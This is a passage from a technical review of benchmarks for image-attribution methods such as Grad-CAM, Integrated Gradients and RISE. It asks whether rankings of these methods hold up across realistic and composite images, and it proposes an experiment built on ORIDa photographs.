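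Some of the changes are probably noise. When Hesse and colleagues trained the networks a second time, the overall scores of the two methods they checked changed by up to 0.039, so Grad-CAM's lead of 0.01 on VGG16 is too small to be meaningful. The change in RISE's ranking is harder to dismiss, since RISE scores 0.07 below Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 but 0.11 above it on ViT-B/16.

Grad-CAM did better than Integrated Gradients on BAM and worse on FunnyBirds, where nothing has a seam. Both tests used ResNet-50, but the reversal is weak evidence about seams because the metrics and object sizes also differ. Hesse and colleagues suspect that coarse maps like Grad-CAM's lose points on FunnyBirds because bird parts such as beaks and feet are small, whereas BAM's objects are a third to half the size of the scene.

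Researchers still use FunnyBirds. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, a 2026 paper, follows the standard FunnyBirds procedure, which slightly widens each part's mask to include the part's edges. In a rendered image those edges belong to the bird, but in a composite the same rule would count attribution on the seam toward the object's score.

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) runs a similar test on photographs by deleting one patch at a time and checking whether deleting patches with more attribution lowers the score more. Half of the training images can have patches missing, so the classifier is trained on images with deletions before it is tested on them. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) applied both kinds of test, using the same three network designs on FunnyBirds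 and on ImageNet.

This is close to the comparison we need, but the two datasets differ in more than realism. On FunnyBirds, the regions are bird parts, which the experimenters removed by inpainting or by covering them with background texture. On ImageNet, they are the 16 squares of a fixed grid. The paper sensibly does not average the two sets of results into one leaderboard.

### How stable are rankings on ordinary photographs?

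If rankings of attribution methods already vary between sets of photographs, a different ranking on composites may not be caused by pasting. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) ranked eight methods on satellite images, food, ImageNet and photographs of places, using six convolutional networks. The study deleted pixels in order of attribution, starting with either the most or the least important, and measured how much accuracy fell.

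They call a rank correlation above 0.8 strong. This is how often they found one:

| What changed | Strong agreement |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 comparisons |
| The set of images | 5 of 18 |
| The order of deletion | 0 of 9 |

Guided Backpropagation, for example, did very well for VGG-19 on ImageNet but came third from last for the same kind of network on food images. The ranking of methods changed much less between successive stages of training the same network. So a correlation of 0.6 between rankings on composites and on photographs would not be unusual, unless rankings on two sets of photographs correlated much more strongly under the same conditions.

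Across all 26 combinations, gradient times input came first and Integrated Gradients second, although both had failed BAM's input independence test in more than 80% of cases. The two tests measure different things, so this doesn't necessarily count against the easy-test argument. Deleting pixels from a photograph doesn't show whether a method would give importance to a dog that has no effect on the output. Gradient times input also roughly estimates how the output changes when a pixel is set to zero, which favors it in any test that deletes pixels this way.

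Other metrics give steadier rankings. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) compared 16 kinds of map over 15 combinations of images and networks. Its top three for pet photographs, chest X-rays and ImageNet differ by only one map. This helps balance the results of Duan and colleagues, but a steady ranking isn't necessarily right. A metric that only rewarded smoothness would rank the same methods highest for almost any images and network.

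### Do verdicts on the metrics carry over?

Domeniconi and colleagues tested the metrics used to evaluate attribution methods rather than the methods themselves. They ran ten attribution methods on four networks, using images of coloured shapes placed over *Where's Waldo?* drawings. All six kinds of shape had the same mix of backgrounds, so the background couldn't help the classifier, and the shape itself served as the correct attribution map. They then checked which of the metrics that don't need a correct map agreed best with this standard. They repeated the check on FunnyBirds, using its own score as the standard.

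Average Drop agreed least on both artificial sets. ARCC, the study's own combination of three measures, did best on the shapes. One of those measures is ROAD, which replaces deleted pixels with a noisy blend of their surroundings. On FunnyBirds, ROAD did about as well as ARCC, so the result for the best metric carried over only partly. The study doesn't report whether the order of the attribution methods also carried over.

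A bad metric remains unreliable even when the images are realistic. Domeniconi and colleagues tested a dummy map, with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It scored about as well as the real methods on Average Drop.

Their ARCC scores on photographs also depend heavily on the network. DeepLift, which compares the network's activity on an image with its activity on a reference input, scored 0.54 for VGG11 and 0.07 for Swin-Tiny, a transformer. Among the ten methods in their standard form, it ranked first on VGG11 and last on Swin-Tiny. Five of the ten are CAM methods, which the study applied to an early layer, so their scores are weak evidence of how Grad-CAM performs as people usually use it.

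### Replacing pixels with realistic content

A deletion test can itself be made more realistic, by painting something plausible where the deleted pixels were. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, do this with Stable Diffusion:

1. They divide the attribution map into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and select the top 10% to 50%.
2. Stable Diffusion inpaints those patches, with the name of the classifier's second choice as the prompt.
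3. The test counts as a success only if the second choice becomes the classifier's answer.
4. They multiply each success by a weight between 0 and 1, which they compute from the method's own maps before and after the edit.

The weight is the share of the pixels most important for the new answer that either lie in the repainted area or were already important for that answer. If 800 of the 1,000 most important pixels meet either condition, the success counts as 0.8.

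The new inpainting metric changed the ranking. On all three convolutional networks, SmoothGrad came first when the metric deleted pixels, blurred them or replaced them with an average colour. SmoothGrad averages the plain gradient over noisy copies of the image. With inpainting, first place went to either Grad-CAM or FullGrad, which adds up gradient information from all the layers. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad had benefited from its scattered maps, because deleting pixels all over a picture can disrupt a network's output whatever the pixels show.

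To check this, they measured how far the real methods' scores were from the score of a random map, on a scale adjusted for each metric:

| Way of replacing pixels | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Inpainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Inpainting separated real maps from random ones best on all three, but on a vision transformer it had no clear advantage over blur or average colour.

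This is the best evidence that unrealistic editing can rank the wrong method first, but it doesn't isolate the effect of realism. The older tests count a change to any other answer as a success, while the new one requires a particular answer. That rule alone could lower SmoothGrad's score. Working in patches may favor Grad-CAM because it highlights broad regions, and the weight raises the scores of methods that highlight newly inpainted areas. Without the weight, the methods' scores were closer together. Testing the old success rule with inpainted pixels and the new rule with blurred ones would show how much each change contributes.

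Cohen and colleagues also asked 22 people to choose between the map their metric ranked higher and the one an older metric ranked higher. People overwhelmingly chose the map favored by the new metric. But they were judging which map looked right for the picture and the answer, and a person can't see which pixels the network used.

### The same maps on two detectors

Kuturin and colleagues compared seventeen maps, including the edge and centre controls, with a random map. They blurred the regions each map ranked highest and measured how much an AI-image detector's score fell. On edited photographs, twelve maps clearly beat the random map with the detector they finally selected, but none did with an earlier version.

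The earlier detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. Its score stayed low no matter what was blurred, so there was almost no change in score for an attribution map to explain. Someone who tested with only that detector might have concluded that all the methods were useless. This is an extreme case, but a pasted-object benchmark could have a milder version of the same problem if its classifier is nearly certain of every answer.

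We can also compare results for the selected detector on 200 photographs with local edits and on 60 images generated entirely by a model. RISE and occlusion are the top two methods on both sets, attention rollout (which traces attention through a transformer's layers) is third on both, and no variant of Grad-CAM shows an advantage on either. When we rank all seventeen maps by the published scores, the rankings for the two sets have a correlation of about 0.83. Only eight maps clearly beat the random one on the generated images, but a real advantage is harder to detect with just 60 images.

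So the ranking of methods held up fairly well when the images changed but the model stayed the same. The result may not extend to pasted objects, because both image sets contain AI-generated content and the task is to spot fakes. It also depends on blurring the regions. When Kuturin and colleagues replaced regions with an average colour instead, on the earlier detector, the advantage of their own region-based methods became a disadvantage.

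### Which conclusions depend on realism?

The claim that a method ignores the model is probably the least affected by unrealistic images. In BAM's model contrast test, both classifiers see the same composite, including its seam. Tests that randomise a network's weights can use unedited photographs. Guided Backpropagation did badly in both kinds of test, so seams are unlikely to explain its poor results. However, it passes a revised version of the random-weights test, and such results can vary a lot with the network. In FunnyBirds, when Grad-CAM was applied to two different species in the same picture, it highlighted the right parts in 93% of comparisons for VGG16 but only 48% for ViT-B/16, where guessing would give about 50%.

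The ranking of methods is less certain. The results above support little beyond large gaps that recur across several networks and metrics. If Grad-CAM scores slightly higher than Integrated Gradients on one ResNet-50, we can infer little about how they would rank on another network, even with the same images. Realism may add to this instability, but we can't tell how much without also measuring the other sources of variation.

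Absolute error rates are the least likely to carry over to other images. BAM's failure rate for input independence depends on a 10% threshold, which Yang and Kim describe as specific to the viewer and the application. The failure rate could also change with the strength of the seam or the brightness of the dog. In Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues' 2022 test with unused tags, the plain gradient's maps matched the tag much more closely on dog photographs than on knee X-rays. Guided Backpropagation still scored worst of the three methods on all three sets of images, so its rank was more stable than the size of the error.

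In the same study, a blurred background was hard to detect from the attribution maps. Pasted objects can't explain this, because the images were real X-rays and photographs with marks added. Someone who doesn't already suspect a particular shortcut may miss it on realistic images too.

### An experiment that varies only realism

A tester could make five versions of each picture, with the same object, scene and position:

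| Version | What still differs from a real photograph |
|---|---|
| Hard paste | Border, light, shadow and noise |
| Blended paste | Light, shadow and noise |
| Blended and harmonized paste | Shadow, noise and any errors in the correction |
| Diffusion edit | Fine texture and whatever the model draws wrongly |
| Real photograph | Nothing |

The tester would run one fixed classifier and the same attribution methods on every version of the images, rank the methods within each version, and compare each ranking with the one for real photographs. With five methods, swapping two that are adjacent in the ranking gives a Spearman correlation of 0.9, and moving the best method to last place gives 0.

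The comparison needs a baseline, which the tester can get by splitting the real photographs into two halves, with different scenes in each, and correlating the method rankings from the two halves. If those rankings correlate at 0.9, while the rankings from hard pastes and photographs correlate at 0.5 on samples of the same size, realism probably matters. If the rankings from the two halves also correlate at only 0.5, the experiment is too noisy to determine whether realism matters.

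Tests should also measure how much adding the object changes the classifier's score in each version of the image, because a harsh seam may affect the score. Judging attributions against this measured effect is fairer than assuming the object has no effect.

If the classifier is trained only on photographs, all the pasted images are out-of-distribution, and if it is trained only on hard pastes, the photographs are out-of-distribution. Training it on all five versions in equal shares would avoid this, but it might teach the network to ignore borders, as mixed blending seems to have done for the kitchen object detector. Running the experiment with both a classifier trained on photographs and one trained on all five versions would show whether the choice of training data affects the results.

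### Using ORIDa for the real photographs

The real photograph is the hardest version to get because someone has to physically put the object in the scene. Kim, Han and colleagues did this in *ORIDa* with 200 objects, such as a duck figurine and a hand-held fan, each in about 50 scenes. They made the collection for training and testing image composition, not for attribution.

ORIDa includes 5,699 sets of five photographs. In each set, one photograph shows the scene without the object, and the other four show the object in different positions. The photographers used a phone on a tripod with a remote control, and kept the shutter speed, sensitivity, white balance and focus fixed. They discarded sets in which the light changed or a pedestrian walked through. The dataset therefore has nearly 23,000 photographs of an object, each with a matching photograph of the empty scene. Each also has an object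 mask, which SAM2 generated from points marked by people.

To make the pasted versions, a tester could cut the duck out of a photograph of another scene and paste it into the empty one, at the same place and size as in the real photograph. The photographers limited changes in the objects' poses, which makes a close match easier to find. The tester would then blend, harmonize or regenerate the paste, using the real photograph as a reference for how the result should look.

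The matching pairs also allow a test of shadows on their own. Let R be the photograph with the duck, E the empty scene and M the duck's mask. Then

M · R + (1 − M) · E

is the real duck, in the right light, without its shadow or reflection. Swapping R and E gives the shadow and reflection without the duck. ORIDa's makers show examples of this second kind, in which an object is gone but its shadow or reflection remains. Comparing the classifier's scores for all four pictures would reveal how much it responds to the duck and how much to the shadow.

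The tester would still have to find a suitable classifier. One option is a network trained on Places-365, a large collection of photographs sorted by type of place, since it could classify the empty scenes without further training. That network's training photographs were not balanced to show ORIDa's kinds of objects equally often in each type of scene, so a mug may be a real clue to a kitchen. The tester can use the empty photograph to measure that effect instead of assuming it is small.

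The four positions in a set share a background, so they shouldn't count as four independent results. Kuturin and colleagues had a similar problem because their 368 edited images came from only 217 scenes. When they treated each scene as one unit, their margins of error grew by 5% to 64%, though no ordering changed. ORIDa's masks may also contain errors. Its small objects on tables and pavements cover a narrower range than BAM's dogs and backpacks in bedrooms and bamboo forests.
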